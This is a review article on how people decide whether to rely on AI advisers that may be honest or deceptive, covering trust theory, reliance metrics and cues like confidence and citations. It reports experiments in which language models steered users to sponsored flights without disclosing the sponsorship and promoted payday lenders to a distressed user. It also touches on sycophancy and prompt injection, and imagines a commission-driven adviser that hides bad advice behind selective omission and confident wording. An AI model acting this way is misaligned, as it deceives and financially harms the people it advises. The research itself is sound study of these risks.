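# Human trust in AI advisers that may be honest or deceptive

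## Trust, reliance and advisers whose aims are unknown

Research on trust in AI advisers examines how people decide whether to act on recommendations from AI systems whose answers they cannot fully check. In a typical case, a woman asks a chatbot which of two investment funds she should buy, and it recommends the first and gives reasons. The chatbot is the adviser, and the woman is the decision-maker because she makes the choice and bears the result.

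To follow the chatbot's recommendation safely, she would need to know what each fund charges, what it holds, and whether it suits money she may want back in three years. She would also need to know whether the chatbot's figures are correct and up to date, and whether somebody gains if she buys the first fund. She could check the charges in an evening by reading the two prospectuses. But if she looked everything up herself, she would have no use for an adviser, and she has no similar document to check for the chatbot's aims.

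Requests like hers are common. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that nearly half of people's exchanges with chatbots seek information or practical guidance. The answers often give little to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined logs of real conversations up to October 2025. Of some 369,000 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The logs show only what users typed back, so a user who opened the official website without mentioning it may count as having accepted the answer.

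### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will serve one's interests when one cannot check, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice, whatever one feels about the adviser. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust, as a clerk does when her employer makes everyone use the same software. Conversely, the woman with the savings may think the chatbot honest and well informed and still choose her fund alone, because she wants to learn how to invest. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with advice, and researchers have to watch them use it to find out.

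Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. The modern discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes a local shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, relying perhaps on the owner's fear of losing money, but they no longer trust the shop. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which involves "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People who trust someone feel betrayed when let down, not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

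The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections to explaining trust as reliance on someone's good will. People trust strangers without assuming the strangers feel good will towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Katherine Hawley offers an alternative that doesn't depend on motives. On her account, to trust someone is to believe she has made a commitment and to rely on her to keep it.

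Both accounts are hard to apply to machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. They can have confidence in it, think it competent and make themselves vulnerable to it, but it has no feelings towards them and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. In Ryan's view, calling this reliance trust draws attention away from the companies that build and use the system. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, rejects the assumption behind this argument, that only agents can be trusted. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. A runner on muddy ground has to rely on the ground, but he does not trust it, because he tests every step. In Nguyen's sense people can trust ropes, their own legs and search engines, and can feel something close to betrayal when these fail.

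The dispute continues. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, agree with the older tradition that trust and honesty apply only to things it is appropriate to treat as persons. They leave open whether any AI system qualifies, but they conclude that developers who argue that a system is safe because it is a mere tool should speak of its reliability, and cannot also appeal to its honesty. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead from reliance and treats trust as a property of it. On this account, trust is high when a person gets good results with little monitoring.

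The woman choosing a fund needs to know whether the chatbot's advice will tend to serve her interests. She can ask that without settling whether a chatbot can betray anyone, so it matters little to her which account of trust is right. Nguyen's account describes her risk fairly well, because the danger begins when she stops questioning the advice. Ryan's is useful later, if the advice was bad and she wants to know where to complain.

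### Ability and goodwill

Trust in a person involves relying on her to be both competent and willing to do something. Either can be missing. Ryan gives the example of a friend who sincerely promises to climb Mount Everest with him but is hopelessly unfit. For a machine, "goodwill" means that whatever the system is in fact working towards fits the decision-maker's interests, and it need not involve any feeling.

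| | With goodwill | Without goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | A chatbot with current figures and no stake in the sale recommends the cheaper fund, which suits her. | A chatbot with the same figures recommends the dearer fund, because its operator earns a commission on it. |
| **Unable** | A chatbot with no stake recommends a fund that has doubled its charges since the chatbot's figures were compiled. | A chatbot built to push the dearer fund has the two sets of charges the wrong way round, and recommends the cheaper one. |

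A single recommendation, good or bad, proves little about an adviser's aims. A deceptive but incompetent adviser sometimes gives good advice by accident. An honest chatbot with outdated data and a chatbot that earns commission may both recommend the same expensive fund with equal confidence. Greater ability would affect the two differently. Better data would correct the honest chatbot's mistake but make the other more dangerous, because it could omit facts more selectively.

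### What counts as deception

A deceptive adviser chooses what to say to produce a false belief or a bad decision. It can do this without saying anything false, and it may tell the truth whenever that helps.

Definitions of deception differ in the mental states they require of the deceiver. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, start from a strict definition, in which the deceiver intentionally makes someone believe the opposite of what the deceiver believes, in order to achieve some further goal. They hold that chatbots such as ChatGPT lack the mental capacities for this. They instead study "banal" deception, in which people form false beliefs that nothing intended them to form. Of the 220 people they surveyed, 54% had encountered over-simplified answers from ChatGPT and 42% had encountered outdated ones. Under the strict definition, these answers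 count as errors rather than deception, and an adviser that gives them is mistaken.

A decision-maker can learn a lot by asking what a chatbot's advice depends on, without settling the hard question of whether a chatbot can intend anything. If the chatbot would have recommended a different fund had there been no commission, then the commission is influencing the advice. An honest error does not depend in this way on who stands to gain.

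We can identify flattery by asking the same question. A flattering adviser aims to please, so if the woman mentions that she leans towards the first fund, it praises that fund, and it would have praised the second just as warmly if she had preferred that one. It may leave her with a false belief, but only as a by-product of pleasing her. A chatbot on commission, by contrast, would push the more expensive fund whichever one she preferred.

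True but one-sided advice is the difficult case. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example from Coleman and Kay (1981). John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before, and she chose her answer so that John would wrongly believe she had not seen him. A lawyer in court who leaves out facts that hurt her client is in a different position, because everyone there knows that her job is to speak for one side.

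So if a salesman lists the first fund's best years without mentioning its charges, that is ordinary salesmanship, but the same list is deceptive when it comes from an adviser that claims to be neutral. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues observe that this is harder to judge with chatbots, because nobody has settled what role they occupy. People address them as friends, doctors, research assistants and legal advisers, sometimes within one conversation. Listeners also believe what they hear by default until something seems wrong, which helps explain why most people are poor at spotting lies.

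### Why an AI adviser might have other aims

The best-documented reason in 2026 is money, since the company that operates a chatbot may earn more from one recommendation than from another. Southern (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had opened its chatbot, ChatGPT, to some financial advertising. In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking on a business's advertisement (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI selects advertisements with a separate system from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If that separation holds, an advertisement for a fund can appear beside the answer the woman receives without shaping it.

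Wu and colleagues tested what happens without such separation. They gave 23 language models the job of a flight-booking assistant, with operator instructions that suggested but did not require favouring certain airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, the user asked for a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor, and models often brought up a sponsored alternative. They rarely lied about it and more often left out information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

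In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them with openly published weights. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently compare two prices, so in the original trials they lacked goodwill in the sense above. Maier and colleagues identify no comparable remedy for harmful products. When told to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, the ten models promoted them to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials.

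These are simulations with invented customers, and newer models have since replaced most of those that Wu and colleagues tested. Newer models are not necessarily better, though, since Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, had the highest rate in the replication, at 81%.

An AI adviser may also flatter users because of how it was trained. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and then making the preferred kind more likely. People may well prefer the answer that agrees with them, particularly when they cannot tell which is correct, and a system trained on many such choices learns to agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) links flattery with greater dependence on the system. That finding is about users, however, and there is little evidence from 2026 that traces a particular adviser's flattery to its training.

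Outsiders may also influence an adviser by planting text in the web pages or program outputs that many chatbots read while composing an answer. The chatbot may then follow that text as if it were an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and the OWASP Gen-AI Security Project ranks it among the ten main risks of language models. Outside influence can also be commercial. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver advertising to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. It is much less clear how often outsiders alter the advice a person receives than what effect an operator's own instructions have.

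The last possibility is that a system acquires a goal in training that nobody chose. Training adjusts a system until its answers score well, but different goals can produce the same scores, and the difference may only appear later, in situations that training did not cover. This possibility has the least evidence from everyday advice. The sponsored-flight experiments have little bearing on it, because the models in them were following a written instruction that an inspector could find and read, and a goal acquired in training would leave no such instruction.

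### The answer-advice-answer experiment

Most experiments on how people use advice follow three steps. A participant first answers a question alone, for instance which of two funds will cost less over ten years. She then sees the adviser's recommendation and answers again, either keeping or changing her first answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found such a sequence in 20 of them. Four presented the advice together with the question, so some studies used both designs.

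Researchers need the participant's first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the adviser followed the advice or already held that view. Since they also know the correct answer, they can see whether a change of mind was an improvement. They measure reliance by counting how often participants change their answers or refuse to. However, people who ask a chatbot for help usually have not written down an answer beforehand, and having to do so may make them more attached to their own view.

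The adviser was a working AI system in 15 of the 22 studies and, in the other seven, a simulation whose advice the experimenter wrote in advance. Simulation lets the experimenter control the adviser's aims as well as its accuracy. The experimenter can make the adviser wrong at random, or only where a wrong answer does the most damage, and the participant sees the same screen either way. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited people without special knowledge of the task, so the results apply more readily to a novice investing her savings than to a professional fund manager.

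## When reliance on advice is appropriate, and how it is measured

The answer-advice-answer experiment lets a researcher judge whether a participant relied on the advice appropriately. Reliance is usually defined as appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

This definition suits a researcher who knows the answers better than it suits the person deciding, who learns which advice was right only afterwards, if at all. Suppose that, given everything the woman choosing a fund could have seen, the chatbot had a 90% chance of being right and she had a 60% chance on her own. If she follows the chatbot and it turns out to be wrong, the definition counts that as over-reliance, even though she would be sensible to do the same again. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision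 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the definition treats all wrong choices alike, whether the person and the adviser had been about equally likely to be right or one had been much more likely.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

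Suppose the woman guesses that a fund will charge her 100 dollars a year, the chatbot estimates 140, and she settles on 120. Her weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. It is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if the advice matches her first guess, because the denominator is then zero.

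Weight of advice measures only reliance, and a researcher can calculate it without knowing the truth. The woman moved too little if the fund charges 150 dollars, but she would have done better to keep her first guess if it charges 105. Over many estimates, going halfway is often a good policy, because when two people are equally accurate and err independently, the average of their guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess. But that reasoning assumes honest errors, which partly cancel out. If an adviser adds 40 dollars to every estimate, a woman who always goes halfway will have her estimates pushed 20 dollars too high, however many she makes.

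### Two rates for right-or-wrong answers

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, a researcher might simply count how often people end up agreeing with right advice. But that count includes people who already had the right answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore set aside every decision in which the first answer and the advice agree. From the rest they calculate two rates:

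- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The two rates need to be read together, because a person who always follows the adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while a person who never does scores the reverse. The method has spread quickly. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the two rates and another ten still used the older count of all decisions.

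In an example of how the rates work, a woman makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. She is right 60 times on her own, and her adviser is right 80 times.

| First answer and advice | Decisions | Right if she never switches | Right if she always follows | Right if she follows selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the adviser right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
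| Only she right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **80** | **82** |

In the last column she accepts 24 of the 30 available corrections and resists 8 of the 10 errors, so both her rates are 80%. She ends with 82 right answers, slightly more than the adviser's 80. The most she could reach is 90, because she and the adviser make the same mistake on 10 questions. The table also shows that the simpler count is flawed, because even if she ignores all the advice and never switches, she still agrees with right advice in 50 of 80 cases.

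Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when a person does better with advice than either she or the adviser does alone. By that standard, getting 82 answers right qualifies but getting 80 right does not. This seems too strict, since a person who always followed the advice would get only two fewer answers right and would save a lot of thought. They also describe an older view, on which it is appropriate for a person who is right half the time to always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time.

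### When some errors cost more than others

The table counts every decision equally. Suppose instead that replacing her right answer with the adviser's wrong one does five times as much harm as a correction does good, and that the adviser is still right 80 times out of 100. Compared with keeping her own answers, always following the adviser now gives +30 − 50, a net loss of 20, because it adds ten of these errors. Following selectively adds only two, which gives +24 − 10, a net gain of 14.

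Average accuracy is a poor guide to an adviser that chooses where to be wrong. A chatbot that earns commission, for example, has an incentive to be accurate about small purchases and wrong about which fund should hold a user's life savings. It could score 80% on a test that counts right answers, the same as a chatbot whose errors fall at random across small and large purchases. A user who knows only that score could trust the chatbot's advice about the fund and lose money.

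How much she loses depends on whether she can tell good advice from bad. If she cannot, and follows a fixed share of the advice that contradicts her, increasing that share helps her when the stakes are equal, so she should follow all of it, but hurts her with the more harmful errors, so she should follow none. If she can partly tell them apart, following advice selectively helps her as long as she accepts right advice more than five-thirds as often as wrong advice.

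Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that when an adviser's errors have no detectable pattern, people should always follow it if it is better than they are on average and never follow it if it is worse. Judging case by case is worthwhile only when the errors are systematic, so that people can learn to recognise them. A deceptive adviser's errors are also systematic, but it has a strong incentive to hide the pattern. Schemmer and colleagues mostly do not address this problem. They argue that developers now often design AI advisers to serve the user, unlike financial advisers who sell whatever raises their own bonus. Researchers can still calculate the two rates for a deceptive adviser, provided that they also record how much harm each error causes.

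### Discrimination and suspicion

A person can come to resist more wrong advice either by getting better at recognising it or by following less advice of every kind. A researcher who counts only the wrong advice she resisted cannot distinguish between the two.

If the woman in the table becomes more suspicious, she might take only 20 of the 30 corrections but resist 9 of the 10 errors. Her relative self-reliance would rise from 80% to 90%, but her right answers would fall from 82 to 79. Her net gain would still rise slightly, from 14 to 15, if the errors are the more harmful kind. If she instead learned to spot one more error while still taking all 24 corrections, she would have 83 right answers and a net gain of 19 with the more harmful errors. Better discrimination like this helps at any stakes, but suspicion helps only when wrong advice does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the good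 advice she rejects.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method psychologists also use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Take the decisions where the advice contradicts the person. Let H be the share of right advice she follows and F the share of wrong advice she follows, which is 1 minus her relative self-reliance. Then:

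- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the woman follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting advice, whatever its quality. When she grew suspicious, her d′ stayed at about 1.7 and her c rose from 0 to about 0.4, so nearly all the change was in her willingness to follow advice.

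Real participants are far worse than she is at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging headlines. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. At those rates, the woman would get 68 of the 100 decisions above right, which is better than her own 60 but well short of the adviser's 80. In the case with expensive errors, the advice would be worth almost nothing to her.

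Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two rates in an experiment where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was 86% accurate on such reviews in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among the 100 participants who saw advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Participants therefore abandoned 28.1% of their right answers after wrong advice, which is close to the rate at which they switched after right advice. They seem mostly to have kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

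The same confusion can make an aid to judgement look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people seem to have shifted towards following the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong. When an adviser is usually right, such a gain can occur simply because people follow it more.

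Suspicion may also have no effect on a person's decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person may doubt a claim but never check it, or check it and miss the error. They cite an experiment in which drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read. Most of the research they review measures reliance and only infers doubt.

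### How much each failing costs

A low d′ shows that someone discriminates badly, but not how much she loses as a result. To measure that loss, Guo and colleagues start with her reliance level, the share of disagreements in which she goes with the adviser, and then compare her results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker. The calculation for the 100 decisions is as follows.

1. The baseline is the best score available to someone who must always use the same source. Here that means always following the adviser, for 80.
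2. The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the question, the woman's first answer and the advice, and each time picks the answer more likely to be right. If that information were enough to settle every disagreement, she would score 90.
3. The woman who follows selectively accepts 24 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so she goes with the adviser in 26 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 65%.
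4. A rational decision-maker who had to follow exactly 26 times would choose 26 occasions when the adviser was right. She would score 50 + 26 + 10, or 86.

Guo and colleagues then divide the woman's shortfall into two parts, each as a fraction of the distance from baseline to benchmark:

- reliance loss = (90 − 86) / (90 − 80) = 0.4
- discrimination loss = (86 − 82) / (90 − 80) = 0.4

The woman loses 0.4 by following too seldom, since the ideal was 30 times, and another 0.4 by following on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues would say she under-relies, because they use over- and under-reliance to describe a person's overall rate of following, not single decisions. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier research. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet studies of the same experiments attribute the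 poor results to people accepting wrong advice. Both can happen when people follow at roughly the right rate but on the wrong occasions.

Because the method uses payoffs, it can also account for stakes. With the larger penalty for errors, the woman's best single policy is to keep her own answers, for a net gain of 0, and the benchmark is +30. A rational decision-maker who followed the advice 26 times would gain 26, while the woman gains 14. Her reliance loss drops to 4/30, or about 0.13, and her discrimination loss stays at 12/30, or 0.4, so failing to tell good advice from bad now accounts for three-quarters of her total loss.

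Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. They found no gain from the AI's explanations and suspected that these made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal judgement about when to follow it would barely have improved on always following it.

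The benchmark is hard to estimate because people rarely face the same question twice. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that a rational person could have known the outcome of each case, which sets the standard too high and can make discrimination look worse than it was. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Another limitation is harder to fix: their rational decision-maker knows how often the adviser is right in each kind of case. The woman doesn't know these rates, and they would soon be out of date if the adviser changed its conduct.

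### Whether people rely too little or too much

Early findings conflicted. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

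*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held across several experiments, including forecasts of which songs would become popular and who would be attracted to whom. The preference was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm's advice was the participant's own estimate. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

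These results conflict less than their titles suggest. People in the first experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas the second set mainly tested the effect of believing that advice came from an algorithm. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies in which Lu and his co-authors tried to reconcile the findings. They propose that people prefer AI for questions where they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If so, the woman might welcome a chatbot's comparison of fund charges but still want to discuss with a person how much risk she can bear. However, preferring one source does not show that she will use its advice well.

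By 2026 reviewers had largely stopped looking for a general tendency. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys economics experiments from 2020 onwards and concludes that neither aversion to algorithms nor appreciation of them describes the results. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is reluctance to hand over a decision to anyone. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better. Jung and Seiter found that people under time pressure lost confidence in their own forecasts and relied more on an algorithm. Chevrier and colleagues found the reverse of the 2015 result: participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. Irlenbusch adds that resistance may be reasonable, for instance when an employee will take the blame for a system's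 error.

The same person can also rely too little on advice in some cases and too much in others. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) trace both mistakes to a failure to distinguish correct advice from wrong. That is probably the larger problem, but Berger and colleagues also found a general reluctance to change one's mind, and the two problems call for different remedies. On the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, participants would have done better by taking more advice. On book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, participants could have improved substantially only by getting much better at telling correct advice from wrong.

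Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance directly and eight measured under-reliance. Yet under-reliance was much more common in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The AI rightly contradicted people in 21% of cases and wrongly in 13%. Given how often people switched to the AI's answer, they rejected a correction in about 14 of every 100 decisions and accepted an error in about three. If each accepted error had done five times as much harm as a rejected correction, the total harm from each type of mistake would have been about equal.

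## The cues people use to judge advice

People in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They had to rely on signs they could observe, such as how sure the AI sounded or whether it cited a source. These signs are cues, and a cue's validity is how strongly it is actually associated with correct or honest advice.

### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists study cues with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik published in 1952. In this model, a person can't directly observe what she wants to know, such as what an adviser is really like, so she judges it from a set of cues. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who infers an illness from symptoms. Each symptom has a validity, which is its correlation with the illness, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the doctor's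 diagnosis.

Researchers often write the judgement as a weighted sum:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Here J is the judgement, each C is a cue, and each β is the weight the person gives that cue. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, who found that people systematically give cues more or less weight than their validity warrants. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes how Schlicker and Langer applied the model to AI. In their version, a user infers a system's trustworthiness from cues, and this perceived trustworthiness may be far from the system's actual trustworthiness.

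Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It sounds sure in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and hesitant in the other 50, of which 35 are right. The correlation between sounding sure and being right is 0.25, so tone is a valid but weak cue. The woman choosing a fund follows 48 of the confident answers and 12 of the hesitant ones, a correlation of 0.73 between tone and her choices. If she has no other cue, about 27 of the 38 hesitant answers she turns down are right.

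If the chatbot's developer learns that users go by tone and makes every answer sound sure, the chatbot still gets 80 right, but users can no longer tell those from the 20 wrong ones by tone. With the same habits, she now follows 96% of all the answers, including about 19 of the 20 wrong ones.

Her mistake in the first case was to give a cue too much weight. In the second, the adviser could produce the cue without effort or loss, so no weight would have made it informative. A cue still helps when the adviser knows people are using it to the extent that a deceptive adviser cannot produce it, or can do so only with effort or loss that an honest one avoids. A cue may also be invalid even before advisers know that people use it. Hartwig and Bond, who first applied the lens model to lying, allow for this, and Blackhurst and colleagues give averted eyes as an example of a popular but objectively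 unreliable sign of lying.

### Confidence and hedging

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that compared 304 people's beliefs before and after they read an AI's answer. Moderately confident wording moved people towards the AI's position. Definitive statements could make them less willing to change sides, and hesitant answers moved some of them away from the AI's suggestion. An adviser would therefore be more persuasive if it sounded fairly sure but not certain, and a language model can do that on request.

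Confident wording also seems to make people worse at finding mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged an AI's written reasoning, some of which contained errors. Confident wording cut their odds of reporting an error by almost 40%, but did not change their agreement with the conclusion or their stated trust. The effect was largest when the reasoning left something out. The chatbots that promoted sponsored flights also usually relied on omission.

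How much weight an AI adviser's confidence deserves depends on how the developer built the system. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Tone can be more informative. When the experimenters in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence in its answer, participants' confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

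Showing uncertainty may not make users trust an AI more. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 American adults. One version highlighted statements in green if other web pages supported them and in orange if they were doubtful. Highlighting lowered trust, even when an answer contained both colours. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but did not help them find its errors. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people thought genuine answers sounded more confident than fabricated ones, which suggests that confidence was a somewhat reliable cue in that study. But people did not think an AI's definite answers sounded any more confident when it sometimes refused to answer.

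An adviser that knows people judge advice by how confident it sounds can easily exploit this. It could express doubt about small matters, where doing so doesn't hurt its interests, and sound certain about the fund that pays commission. Matching an AI's wording to its internal confidence helps only if the developer wants the AI to convey that confidence honestly.

### Explanations and fluent writing

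*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment comparing explanations with sources. The 308 participants received difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came alone, others with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

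| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants said they would be likely to ask one, compared with 28% when it included an explanation.

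Theta was much less accurate than a good chatbot. If people agreed with a better adviser at the same rates, those given only explanations would get more answers right than those given only sources once the adviser was right more than about 75% of the time, but only because they would follow it more often.

Not every experiment finds such an effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with and without explanations reported almost the same reliance (32 to 34 on a scale from 10 to 50) and the same confidence in their decisions. The AI's stated certainty did affect their confidence, which averaged 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was sure and 5.6 when it was not. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the explanations it tested substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed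 their accuracy. Theta's explanations may have had more influence because participants knew little about the questions.

Kim and colleagues' method also shows how easily a chatbot can justify a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT why the answer was correct, and it supplied an explanation. Yet in a smaller study, in which they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, many took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. A chatbot that recommends a fund because of the commission can just as easily justify the choice by citing the fund's long record and wide spread of shares.

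Length and fluency have a similar effect. In the experiment with 304 people, more detailed answers also moved people's beliefs towards the AI's. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer explanations and that surface features influence them more when they are short of time or knowledge. Chatbots tend to write at length because developers train them on people's preferences. In a study described in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), several people called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

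None of these experiments varied fluency alone, so its separate effect is uncertain. Fluency is a less valid cue for judging a chatbot's advice than a person's, because a well-written letter from a human adviser shows at least some education or effort, while a modern chatbot writes well whether it is right or wrong.

### Cited sources

Sources, unlike explanations, helped participants tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. Adding them to Theta's bare answer raised agreement by 6 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. The sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of discovering a mistake. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Some of that gap may exist because more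 careful people click more.

Other experiments suggest that people trust an answer more just because it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. Some participants saw one or five citations, either to relevant web pages or to pages picked at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

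Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address in only 193 of 1,976 cases (9.8%). Those who checked a citation this way trusted the answer less. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust only when participants didn't check them.

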